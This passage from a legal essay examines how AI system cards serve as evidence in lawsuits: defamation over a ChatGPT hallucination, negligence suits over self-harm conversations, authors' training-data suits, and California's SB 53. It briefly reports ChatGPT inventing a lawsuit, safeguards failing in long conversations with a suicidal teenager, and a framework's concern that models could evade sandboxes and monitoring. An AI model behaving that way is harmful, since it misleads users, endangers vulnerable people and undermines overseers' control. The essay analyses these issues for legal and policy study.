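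A card did reach Cason from outside the case. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) wrote a *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* for a New York University law clinic that supported neither side, and they cited both the GPT-4 system card and the GPT-4 technical report. They quoted OpenAI's observation in the card that hallucinations "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users learn to trust the model. Their point was that a disclaimer should not automatically defeat a defamation claim. (The clinic also persuaded Cason to unseal parts of the record, which neither party opposed, as her *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) notes.)

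Walters could have made more of that card than the clinic did. In it, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding one kind of hallucination, and 29 points better at avoiding another, in which a model adds its own inventions to a text it has been given. OpenAI published those figures seven weeks before Riehl's conversation, so at the time of that conversation it was still offering the older model despite having a more accurate one.

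The figures would not have been enough for Walters to win the case. ChatGPT invented the lawsuit after failing to open a link, which neither test quite measured, and an expert would still have had to explain why a careful company would have withdrawn GPT-3.5 Turbo or made it refuse such requests. But Walters could have used the figures to propose a specific alternative. Musser and colleagues had urged Cason to ask whether Walters could name a design decision that would have prevented the output, and the only one he named was not releasing the product.

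### *The T.J. Hooper*

Goldman sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice. The company is so dominant, he writes, that it "essentially sets its own industry standard" and will probably always meet it. Smaller developers may fail to meet that standard.

American negligence law has held since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a defendant can follow industry custom and still be negligent. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs had heard the forecasts and taken shelter. Radios were cheap and they worked, but only one company made a practice of fitting them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable for the lost barges anyway. He wrote that custom is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices,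 and courts have the last word on what care requires.

Georgia's rule for publishers defers more to the profession. The state's courts have held that the profession sets the standard of care "to a substantial degree", and that proof of the standard would normally come from an expert. In that respect defamation is closer to medical malpractice than to a shipping accident. Most negligence claims over physical harm from a chatbot would fall under the ordinary rule. Under California's standard jury instruction, for example, custom is only one factor, and following it does not excuse unreasonable conduct. *Walters* therefore gives OpenAI little help in *Raine*, where a jury may hear that the company tested GPT-4o as thoroughly as anybody tested a chatbot in 2024 and still find the testing careless.

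Strict liability further limits the use of industry custom. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), a driver blamed his crash on the lack of electronic stability control in his pickup truck, and Toyota pointed out that other makers did not fit it as standard equipment either. The California Supreme Court held that such evidence may help a jury weigh one design against another, but that a maker may not use it simply to argue that it behaved as well as its competitors, because the claim concerns the product, not the maker's conduct.

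System cards are convenient evidence of industry custom because they are public and dated. An expert could collect every card from the year before an injury and count how many developers reported multi-turn tests on self-harm. The count would miss any tests that developers ran but did not publish. If the count were low for April 2025, the Raines could still argue that the industry had lagged, provided they proved that longer tests were affordable at the time and would have exposed the fault.

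### How courts have used standards

Hand's reasoning is more than ninety years old. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) looked at whether courts still reason this way about technology. They surveyed a sample of decisions published in the law reports, on subjects from railways and cars to medical devices and digital platforms. By "standard" they mean any agreed way of doing something, including government rules, the specifications of engineering bodies, industry custom and a company's own policies.

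They found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that breach of one is rarely enough by itself. Breach of a statute can count for more, which matters for California's frontier AI law. A standard's weight as evidence depends on what a party offers it to prove, whether it covers the defendant and the risk at issue, whether it reflects what people knew at the time, and whether a reliable expert presents it.

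Hurwitz and Lu sort the decisions by what the standard was meant to prove. Their seven categories fit system cards well, although the examples in the right-hand column are not theirs.

| What the standard is offered to prove | How a party might use a system card |
|---|---|
| Duty | A promise to monitor conversations, as a sign that the developer took on that job |
| Breach or defect | A test that most developers report and the defendant did not run |
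| Feasibility of a safer design | A safeguard that was already working in another product |
| Knowledge or notice | A risk that the developer named before the injury |
| Causation and the injured person's own fault | Advice to users that this user ignored |
| Deception or breach of warranty | A description of a safeguard that the product lacked |
| Damages | A release that broke the developer's own safety threshold, in support of punitive damages |

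Hurwitz and Lu call the number of reported cases in their survey relatively small and say that later versions should include unreported ones. Most lawsuits settle, and many trial rulings are never reported, so the sample cannot show how often a standard determines what a company pays in those cases. Hurwitz and Lu also disclose that they used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article. Still, their main finding agrees with the older case law, and it would be surprising if AI cases went the other way. AI standards are appearing unusually early, before there is much experience of accidents, and Hurwitz and Lu think courts are unlikely to treat them either as defining a developer's duty or as a safe harbour.

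Courts often treat standards first as a question of evidence. The parties argue less about whether a standard defines reasonable care than about whether the jury should hear of it.

### When a company breaks its own rules

That disagreement is greatest over internal policies, and courts have long been divided on how to treat them. Hurwitz and Lu put these policies in a separate category from regulations, the specifications of standards bodies and ordinary custom, and they note that an internal standard can be only an aspiration.

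California lets juries consider an employer's own safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a police car answering an emergency call collided with a motorist, who died. The trial judge excluded the police department's bulletins on emergency driving, and the California Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. An employer that writes a safety rule has presumably judged the precaution to be practical, so the rule is evidence of what due care requires. The jury may still decide that the rule required more or less than due care.

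The Indiana Supreme Court was warier in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section, and the jury saw parts of the company's manual on dealing with spills. The trial judge told jurors that they could treat the company's rules as evidence of what it recognised as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. It explained that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does, and should be able to adopt best practices without turning them into legal requirements.

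The two decisions are more similar than they look, because neither court let an internal rule settle the case, and the Indiana court objected to what the judge said about the manual rather than to the manual itself. But the difference could matter a good deal to a developer that has published a strict safety framework. In Indiana, the developer could insist that the judge not suggest that the framework sets the legal minimum. In California, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's own rules show which precautions it thought practical.

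The reasoning in *Dillenbeck* is strongest for a rule that tells staff what to do. A developer that skips a test its framework requires before release can hardly call that precaution impractical. The reasoning is much weaker for a sentence such as "we are committed to the highest standards of safety", which records no judgment about any precaution. Plaintiffs will quote such sentences anyway. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a lawyer who writes for corporate compliance staff, warns that they can be "reframed as a self‑imposed duty that the organization failed to meet". She advises companies to continue to have policies, but to write ones they actually carry out.

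The rule must also concern the danger that caused the injury. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. If the company had cut short a test of GPT-4o's biological weapons risk to release the model sooner, that would look bad to a jury, but it would show almost nothing about whether GPT-4o was safe for a suicidal teenager.

### When a promise creates a duty

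Och's "self-imposed duty" goes further than evidence of care. There is a doctrine, negligent undertaking, under which a company can owe a duty because it took on a task that it was free to leave alone. Many courts follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. It applies when somebody undertakes to provide a service to another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If they perform it carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they may be liable, but only if one of three further conditions holds:

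- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person; or
- the harm happened because the other party or the third person relied on the undertaking.

(Section 323 is the companion rule for harm to the person who receives the service. It has the first and third conditions.)

The conditions exist because the law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers. Suppose a developer offers to scan conversations for signs of suicide risk and does it badly. A user whom the scan missed is no worse off than if the developer had never offered, and holding the developer liable for the miss alone would discourage it from trying. But if a mother stopped checking her son's phone because the developer had promised to alert her, the promise deprived the boy of a protection he would otherwise have had. For the same reason, courts generally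 measure an increase in risk against the situation without the undertaking, so failing to reduce a danger does not count as increasing it.

A general research programme is seldom enough to show that a company took on responsibility for a product's safety. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women who blamed silicone breast implants for their illnesses sued Dow Chemical, part-owner of the company that made the implants. They said Dow Chemical had been careless in its many years of research on the toxicity of silicones. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because it had not, by doing that research, taken on the job of making sure the implants were safe. Most of a system card describes testing of this general kind. A bare statement of intent, such as OpenAI's plan to "further study" emotional reliance, is weaker still unless the company started the work or somebody acted on the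 statement.

The wording of a promise matters too, because the duty extends only as far as the undertaking. When Anthropic added the word "frontier" to its commitment in the Opus 4.6 card, it narrowed what anyone could later claim it had undertaken.

Under section 324A, the reliance can be that of "the other", the party who received the service. This helps users, since hardly any of them read system cards. Suppose a company builds a children's homework app on another developer's model, and drops its own self-harm filter because the developer has undertaken to screen all conversations for self-harm. If the screening fails and a child is injured, the child might have a claim against the developer without ever having heard of the card. The app company's emails about dropping the filter would be the crucial evidence.

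In the ChatGPT cases, the doctrine may add little for users, because a company that supplies a product to the public ordinarily owes its users reasonable care even if it has promised nothing. It could matter more to people whom a user harms, such as the woman who alleges that OpenAI restored the account of a man who was targeting her. She would have to show that she relied on OpenAI's monitoring, or that it left her in more danger than no monitoring would have. OpenAI would say that restoring the account only returned her to the position she was in before it intervened.

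### Using one developer's card against another

Suppose an Anthropic system card described a safeguard a year before an injury that involved ChatGPT. The injured person's lawyer would want to show the jury that card. But OpenAI did not write it, so the party-opponent rule does not apply, and the card is hearsay if the lawyer offers it to prove that the safeguard worked.

Anthropic's description of the safeguard is not hearsay if the lawyer offers it only to show that the idea was public and that OpenAI could have known about it. Used this way, it helps to prove notice and, in part, that a safer design was feasible. To finish proving feasibility, the lawyer must show that the safeguard worked, that it would have worked in ChatGPT, and that its cost was reasonable. That requires testimony from somebody at Anthropic or, more realistically, an expert.

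Experts may base their opinions on material that the jury could not otherwise see, if others in the field would reasonably rely on it. AI researchers routinely read one another's system cards, so reasonable reliance should not be hard to establish. Repeating a card's contents to the jury is harder, because Federal Rule 703 normally allows experts to disclose such material only if its value in explaining the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), experts in California courts may relate the general knowledge of their field but may not present hearsay about the facts of the particular case as true. It seems to be general knowledge that developers were running multi-turn tests by a certain date, but a rival's exact score is more open to argument.

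Musser and colleagues recommended this kind of comparison to Cason. Under Georgia law, they explained, an alternative design must have been a "marketable reality and technologically feasible" when the maker designed the product, and competitors' designs are often important evidence of that. They gave two examples of methods for reducing hallucinations, but neither would have helped Walters, because a plaintiff needs a safeguard that the defendant lacked and that existed when the product was designed. One was a 2022 Anthropic paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method White said OpenAI was also using. The other was OpenAI's o1 model, which reasons step by step before it answers, but OpenAI announced it sixteen months after Riehl's conversation.

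Plaintiffs in later ChatGPT suits allege that safer alternatives to GPT-4o existed, including ending conversations about self-harm and "effective guardrails deployed elsewhere", according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). "Elsewhere" could mean rivals' products or other parts of OpenAI's own. Guardrails in OpenAI's own products would be easier to prove, because the company's statements about them are admissible against it as party admissions.

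Even an expert who has a rival's system card should hesitate to compare its scores with the defendant's, because developers write and grade their own tests. Running both models on the same conversations would be sounder but expensive. Musser and colleagues concede that asking plaintiffs for a reasonable alternative design may make some suits more expensive, since plaintiffs may need experts on how the industry builds its models.

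Defendants can use rivals' system cards too. White's evidence that every major model hallucinates was such a comparison, and Walters did not rebut it. In a negligence case over a death, the plaintiffs' expert would probably reply, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, that if every developer's model failed in long conversations about suicide and a practical remedy was available, all the developers may have been careless.

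## Authors' suits over training data: what disclosure costs and what silence proves

An author who sues over training data has less to prove than the families in the ChatGPT cases, who have to connect a test score to a death. The author must show ownership of a valid copyright and that the defendant copied the work, and a developer that names its training data has nearly conceded the copying. Three groups of authors have based complaints on such statements by Meta, Apple and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Their suits give other developers a reason to disclose less, so it matters what a court may infer when a developer says nothing.

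### From a list of data to a list of books

Meta's February 2023 paper introducing LLaMA listed 85 gigabytes of the model's training data as "Books", which Meta said came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, and from "the Books3 section of ThePile". On 7 July 2023 the writers Richard Kadrey, Christopher Golden and Sarah Silverman sued Meta. Their *Complaint* (Saveri, Zirpoli, Young and colleagues, 2023) traced Books3 to Bibliotik, a "shadow library", or site that distributes copyrighted books without permission. EleutherAI, the research group that assembled The Pile, had written that Books3 came from Bibliotik, and the man who compiled Books3 had said that it contained all of Bibliotik, some 196,640 books. The lawyers attached a list of their clients' titles that appear in Books3.

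*Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, filed in March 2024, relied on a model card. NVIDIA had stated on Hugging Face that each of its NeMo Megatron models "was trained on 'The Pile' dataset prepared by EleutherAI". In their *Complaint* (2024), Saveri, Butterick, Matson and colleagues reasoned that NVIDIA "necessarily" trained the models on Books3, because Books3 is part of The Pile.

That inference is reasonable but not certain, since a developer can train on only part of a dataset. NVIDIA later made this argument about another model, Megatron 345M, saying it had used parts of The Pile other than Books3. It asked the judge to accept information about The Pile from a website as established fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that he declined because being publicly available online is not enough to qualify a document for that treatment. A developer's documentation can therefore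 help an author survive a motion to dismiss more easily than it can help the developer win one.

The plaintiffs in *Hendrix v. Apple*, filed in September 2025, had to look beyond the model card. On the card for OpenELM, a family of small language models, Apple had mentioned only "a subset of RedPajama", another public dataset. A table in Apple's research paper identified the subset as "Books". In the *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Gould, Butterick and colleagues cite RedPajama's documentation, which until about April 2024 described "Books" as a copy of Books3. In October 2025, two university professors filed a second proposed class action that also relied on OpenELM and Books3, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors* (2025) reports.

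Apple's published documents were only party admissions, which it could have disputed. In its answer of March 2026, Apple (2026) turned part of them into judicial admissions. It admitted that it trained OpenELM on the "Books" subset, and that RedPajama included a dataset "sometimes referred to as 'Books3.'" It did not admit copying the plaintiffs' books, saying it lacked the knowledge to admit or deny whether Books3 contained them. The plaintiffs still have to prove that it did, which a search of the dataset should settle.

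### What copying leaves undecided

A developer that copied a book can still win if its use was fair. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. A training-data list is good evidence of how much the developer took but almost no evidence of the effect on the market. The court decided *Kadrey* on the lack of evidence about that effect.

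By the end of 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria had dismissed every claim except the one for copying books to train LLaMA, which Meta had not asked him to dismiss (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026)). In June 2025 he ruled that the training was fair use. He found it highly transformative, meaning that Meta had used the books for a very different purpose, and the authors had no evidence of harm to their market (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026)). In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he also wrote that companies "have been unable to resist the temptation" to use protected works without permission, and suggested that authors with better evidence of market harm would often win. The ruling covers only the thirteen authors then in the case. They have since asked his permission to appeal, citing conflicting decisions on the question (Law360's *Meta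 AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

The dispute with Meta has moved to facts not in the LLaMA paper. In discovery, authors learned that Meta had downloaded books from other shadow libraries, including LibGen and Anna's Archive. Some downloads used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a user who downloads a file may also upload pieces of it to others. Distributing a book that way is a separate act from training on it. Chhabria has set the first trial in the related cases, Entrepreneur Media's suit, for 3 May 2027, with a hearing on 25 February on motions that could end the case (PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026)).

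*Nazemian* is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let most of the claims proceed (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026)). In his ruling, the use of The Pile supported the claim that NVIDIA itself copied the books. It also helped to show that NVIDIA knew about infringement by its customers, because the company had allegedly given them scripts for downloading the same dataset. He dismissed one claim, for profiting from infringement that NVIDIA could have controlled, but allowed the authors to replead it. NVIDIA argues in the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2025) that the authors want a right to control "uncopyrightable facts and ideas". In October 2026 the parties were still arguing about whether a download made after the agreed cutoff date of July 2024 justified more discovery (PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers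 disclosed a further download* (2026)).

*Hendrix* has no reported fair use ruling yet. The *Joint Statement re Case Schedule* (2026) contains a proposal that the judge decide Apple's defence before considering whether the case can proceed as a class action.

A published data list may even help the developer on two points. Damages are much higher for wilful infringement, and a company that named its source in a research paper can argue that it thought it had nothing to hide. Authors also have three years to sue, and in California's federal courts that period usually starts when they discovered the copying or should have. If the list was published, the developer can argue that the three years began on the day of publication.

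### What the same companies said about later models

Meta's Llama 2 paper, which did not specify what was in its "new mix" of public data, appeared on 18 July 2023, eleven days after the *Kadrey* complaint. Meta had probably written most of the paper by then, so the timing doesn't show that the suit made the company withhold the details. In March, before any authors had sued it over their books, OpenAI had withheld the details of GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety.

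In April 2024, Apple published a table of the datasets used to train OpenELM. In July, it said it had trained the models behind Apple Intelligence, its commercial AI service, on licensed data, pages gathered by its own web crawler, and "publicly-available or open-sourced datasets" that it did not name. Apple had published the detailed account nine months after *Kadrey* showed how authors could use one in a lawsuit, and nobody had yet sued it over either account. The difference is more consistent with concern about competitors than with fear of litigation, because OpenELM was a research project that Apple wanted other researchers to reproduce.

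The risk of litigation does not always stop a company from disclosing training data. In August 2025, while *Nazemian* was pending, NVIDIA released much of the data it had used to train a newer model, Nemotron Nano 2. The release doesn't prove that NVIDIA was indifferent to lawsuits, since it may have chosen the data it considered safest.

Meta's case offers direct evidence that such fear played a part. In emails made public in *Kadrey*, a product director listed ways to reduce the risks of using LibGen, including not disclosing that Meta had used it. No comparable email has become public for most developers. Their data has also become harder to summarise, because more of it is synthetic or licensed under contracts that may restrict what they can publish. Meta's 29-point fall in the Transparency Index covers far more than training data, so it is not evidence for one of these causes over another.

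The potential damages are large enough to influence any company's lawyers. Federal law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If every book in Books3 qualified, the minimum would be about $147 million, though many would not, because authors must have registered their copyrights in time. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and a judge has given the settlement final approval (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). That settlement concerned books from two other shadow libraries, and the details of those downloads emerged in discovery.

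Silence about training data protects a developer less than it seems to, because it mainly makes it harder for an author to write a complaint that survives dismissal. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a suit against the software company Databricks, then let it proceed in April 2026 after the authors added evidence from discovery (Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026)). Even a vague paper can guide discovery. The *Kadrey* authors asked the court to make Meta produce data it had mentioned in particular sections of its Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374*).

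### Why silence ought to be bad news

The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Hendrix* treat Apple's vagueness as evidence. They argue that readers should take "publicly-available or open-sourced datasets" to mean pirated works, and allege that Apple obscured its sources to hide its use of copyrighted material. Economists have formalized this kind of suspicion.

Grossman and Milgrom considered, in separate 1981 papers, a seller who knows the quality of a product and can either prove it to buyers or stay silent, but cannot lie. Sellers with good products disclose, so buyers think less of those who stay silent. The best of the silent sellers then gains by disclosing too, and this repeats until almost no seller stays silent, a process economists call unravelling.

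Suppose five developers have run the same safety test, with failure rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Readers know the five rates but not which developer has which. They assume that a silent developer has the average rate of the silent group, and each developer wants readers to believe its rate is low. If publishing is free, it goes like this:

| Silent developers' rates | Average readers assume | Who gains by publishing |
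|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6% | The 2% and 4% developers |
| 6, 8, 10 | 8% | The 6% developer |
| 8, 10 | 9% | The 8% developer |
| 10 | 10% | Nobody |

Under these conditions, only the developer with the worst rate stays silent, and readers can still work out that rate, so a missing score would be as informative as a published one.

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the result does not hold if disclosure is costly. In the example, suppose publishing harms each developer as much as a 3.5-point increase in the figure readers assume, whether through lawsuits or by helping its rivals. The 2% developer still publishes, because readers would otherwise assume 6%, and the four-point gain outweighs the harm. The average for the remaining four is then 7%. The 4% developer would gain only three points by publishing, so it stays silent, as do the other three. Readers assume 7% for all four, which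 is too high for the 4% developer and too low for the 10% one.

Dye (1985) found that a seller may also stay silent because it has no information to disclose. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five rates, and only one of each pair has run the test. Publishing is free again, but readers can't tell who has tested. The five untested developers have to stay silent, and their average rate is 6%. If the tested developers at 8% and 10% also stay silent, the silent group's average rises to only about 6.9%. Both are therefore better off staying silent, while the tested developers at 2%, 4% and 6% publish. When xAI released Grok 4 without a card, outsiders were in much the same position as these readers until a company adviser said that it had run tests.

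The models also depend on readers being suspicious of silence. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people were not suspicious enough of undisclosed information, so senders with poor results profited by withholding them. Ordinary chatbot users rarely know that system cards exist, so they are unlikely to do better. A safety score is also less certain than the quality disclosed in these models, because developers choose their own tests.

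For training data, the theory only modestly supports the inference about Apple. Apple had at least two reasons to withhold details of its data, since competitors could use them and authors could sue over them. The first reason would apply even if every book were licensed. In its answer, Apple admitted that the datasets for some of the later models "contained books or portions thereof". Its paper had not disclosed this, but the books could have been licensed, out of copyright or pirated.

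### When a court may hold silence against a company

American courts are more cautious than Grossman and Milgrom about drawing conclusions from silence. An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. Judges allow one mainly when a party destroyed or withheld something it had a duty to keep or produce. A developer that never published a system card has usually breached no such duty. Its internal results may still exist, and the plaintiff's remedy is to request them in discovery.

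Spoliation is the destruction or serious alteration of evidence that a party should have preserved for litigation. The duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which may be before anyone files one. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies to lost electronic records if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and other evidence cannot replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. Before telling jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, the judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of it, and even gross carelessness does not meet that standard.

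Meta's case shows that a suspicious deletion does not by itself justify an inference against the company. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted on or about 13 July 2023. Meta deleted the data about six days after Kadrey sued, so it can hardly say that litigation was unforeseeable. But the order concerns discovery in related suits by three publishers, and there is no reported finding of spoliation. Meta might show that it kept other copies or records, or that it deleted the data for an innocent reason. In *Kadrey*, the *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) had separately alleged that Meta "destroyed" evidence of what it had distributed.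 To get the presumption for either the deleted data or the distribution evidence, a plaintiff would have to prove intent.

In California, Section 413 of the Evidence Code lets jurors consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence. Section 412 may be more useful where a developer relies on its system card. Under that section, jurors should view weaker evidence with distrust if the party offering it could have produced stronger evidence. A company that defended itself with a summary score while withholding the underlying conversations would risk having jurors instructed to distrust the score.

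The position changes if the law requires a company to create the record. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages but could not prove their hours because their employer had not kept the records federal law required. The Supreme Court let them prove approximate hours by reasonable inference and left the employer to rebut the estimate with evidence. A plaintiff could similarly argue that a developer that skipped a test report required by statute should bear the resulting uncertainty. California's frontier AI law makes that argument available for some documents, but a court would have to decide whether a private plaintiff could use it.

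Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and proposes that developers or deployers be required to keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, actions and approvals. If the logs were missing, or if the company had designed them selectively to favour itself, a court could draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof. The proposal is attractive because only the company can decide what the system records. But complete logs would contain much private conversation, and Yao's rule would treat a gap as evidence of defective design even where no existing law required the record. A court would need a new duty before it could apply the same idea to a missing system card.

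In the meantime, plaintiffs can cite a system card's silence in a complaint. Judges tend to accept allegations made "on information and belief" if the defendant holds the facts and something else makes the allegations plausible. If discovery confirms that the company did not run a test, plaintiffs can also argue that a careful company would have run it.

### Making disclosure cheaper

If candour increases a company's legal risk, legislators could reduce that risk by creating a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would keep candid internal reviews out of court. A federal judge in Washington recognised something like it in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), protecting meetings where hospital staff reviewed their treatment of patients. Few courts have extended it to product safety. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused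 to protect a ship's routine safety reviews from disclosure to an injured seaman, reasoning that companies have good reasons to conduct such reviews anyway. California's courts cannot create privileges, so the state legislature would have to do it.

A privilege of this kind is also a poor fit for system cards. It protects confidential documents, and a card is public, so it could cover only the test records behind the card, which would show when OpenAI first saw its safeguards fail in long conversations. A company might publish more freely if it knew nobody could check the card against those records, but readers would have less reason to believe what it published. The privilege also would not help a developer worried about authors' suits, because a list of datasets is not a safety review.

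A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI products with clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and its instructions to the model, among other conditions. This would reward disclosure directly, but the quality of the cards is a problem. Reed and colleagues found that even leading developers met about half or fewer of the applicable reporting criteria for weapons tests, so granting immunity for any card at all would favour developers over injured clients. A legislature could require independent checks first, or offer less than immunity, such as a bar on using the card itself to prove fault.

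Supporters of protected reporting often point to aviation. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them unless they involve an accident or a crime. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which contain the board's conclusions, out of civil suits for damages, but litigants can still use its investigators' factual reports. Similarly, in health care, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of errors to specialised organisations under a strong privilege that does not cover the patient's original medical record.

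An AI version could let developers report failed tests and dangerous incidents to a confidential body while leaving transcripts, model versions and dates open to discovery. This is the most promising proposal because it protects the company's analysis without hiding what happened to the injured person. But aviation also has compulsory investigations and licensed operators, while AI developers face much less outside scrutiny. Hospitals and patients have also fought for years over which documents the privilege covers, and a developer's lawyers would have a strong incentive to claim it for embarrassing material. The public might also learn less than it does from today's system cards.

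In the five-developer example, if a safe harbour cut the cost of publishing from 3.5 points to 2.5, the 4% developer would join the 2% one in publishing, and the other three would stay silent. At 1.5 points, the 6% developer would publish too. The two worst would stay silent until the cost fell below one point, so getting them to publish would probably take a legal requirement.

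## California's frontier AI law and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish their findings on catastrophic risks when they release a model. They can do this in a system card. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a campaign group had accused OpenAI of breaking it, using OpenAI's system card as its main evidence.

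### What SB 53 requires

The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, judges its safeguards, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law lets the company choose the thresholds.

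Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework. A developer can comply by putting all this in a system card or model card. xAI published Grok 4's card six weeks after releasing the model, which would break the law if it did the same today with a model above the threshold.

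The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the danger that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer could therefore drop every self-harm score from its next card and still comply with the law.

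The law makes accuracy a legal duty for only part of a system card. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban also covers statements outside system cards, such as those in blog posts and interviews. It exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

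Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. That gives a litigant a specific document to request. But the duty to keep information applies only to what was redacted, and a developer that writes a short summary may have nothing to redact. OpenAI describes the cybersecurity safeguards section of its GPT-5.3-Codex card as a public summary of a longer internal report. It is unclear whether leaving details out of a summary counts as redacting them, and SB 53 has no general requirement to keep test transcripts.

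Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law has no rule for counting violations. Its penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that published a false card would face none under this law.

The good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not its failure to follow its framework. A developer that honestly and reasonably misread its own rules might therefore escape a penalty for saying it had complied but still owe one for not complying. This distinction matters in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

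### The disputed safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says it was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said this classification required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI did not appear to have in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply. The group makes the same charge in its newsletter (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). It did not sue OpenAI, and could not have done so under SB 53.

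The disputed wording comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, one entry in the safeguards column begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment". The column beside it lists the risks, including that models able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk, but the sentence about this risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

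The Midas Project reads the safeguards entry literally and argues that, because the model was High, OpenAI needed the safeguards before using it widely inside the company, however autonomous it was. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI reads the two columns together and concludes that the safeguards apply only when a High model also has long-range autonomy. In a note in the system card, it conceded that the wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest the other reading, and promised to clarify it in future versions.

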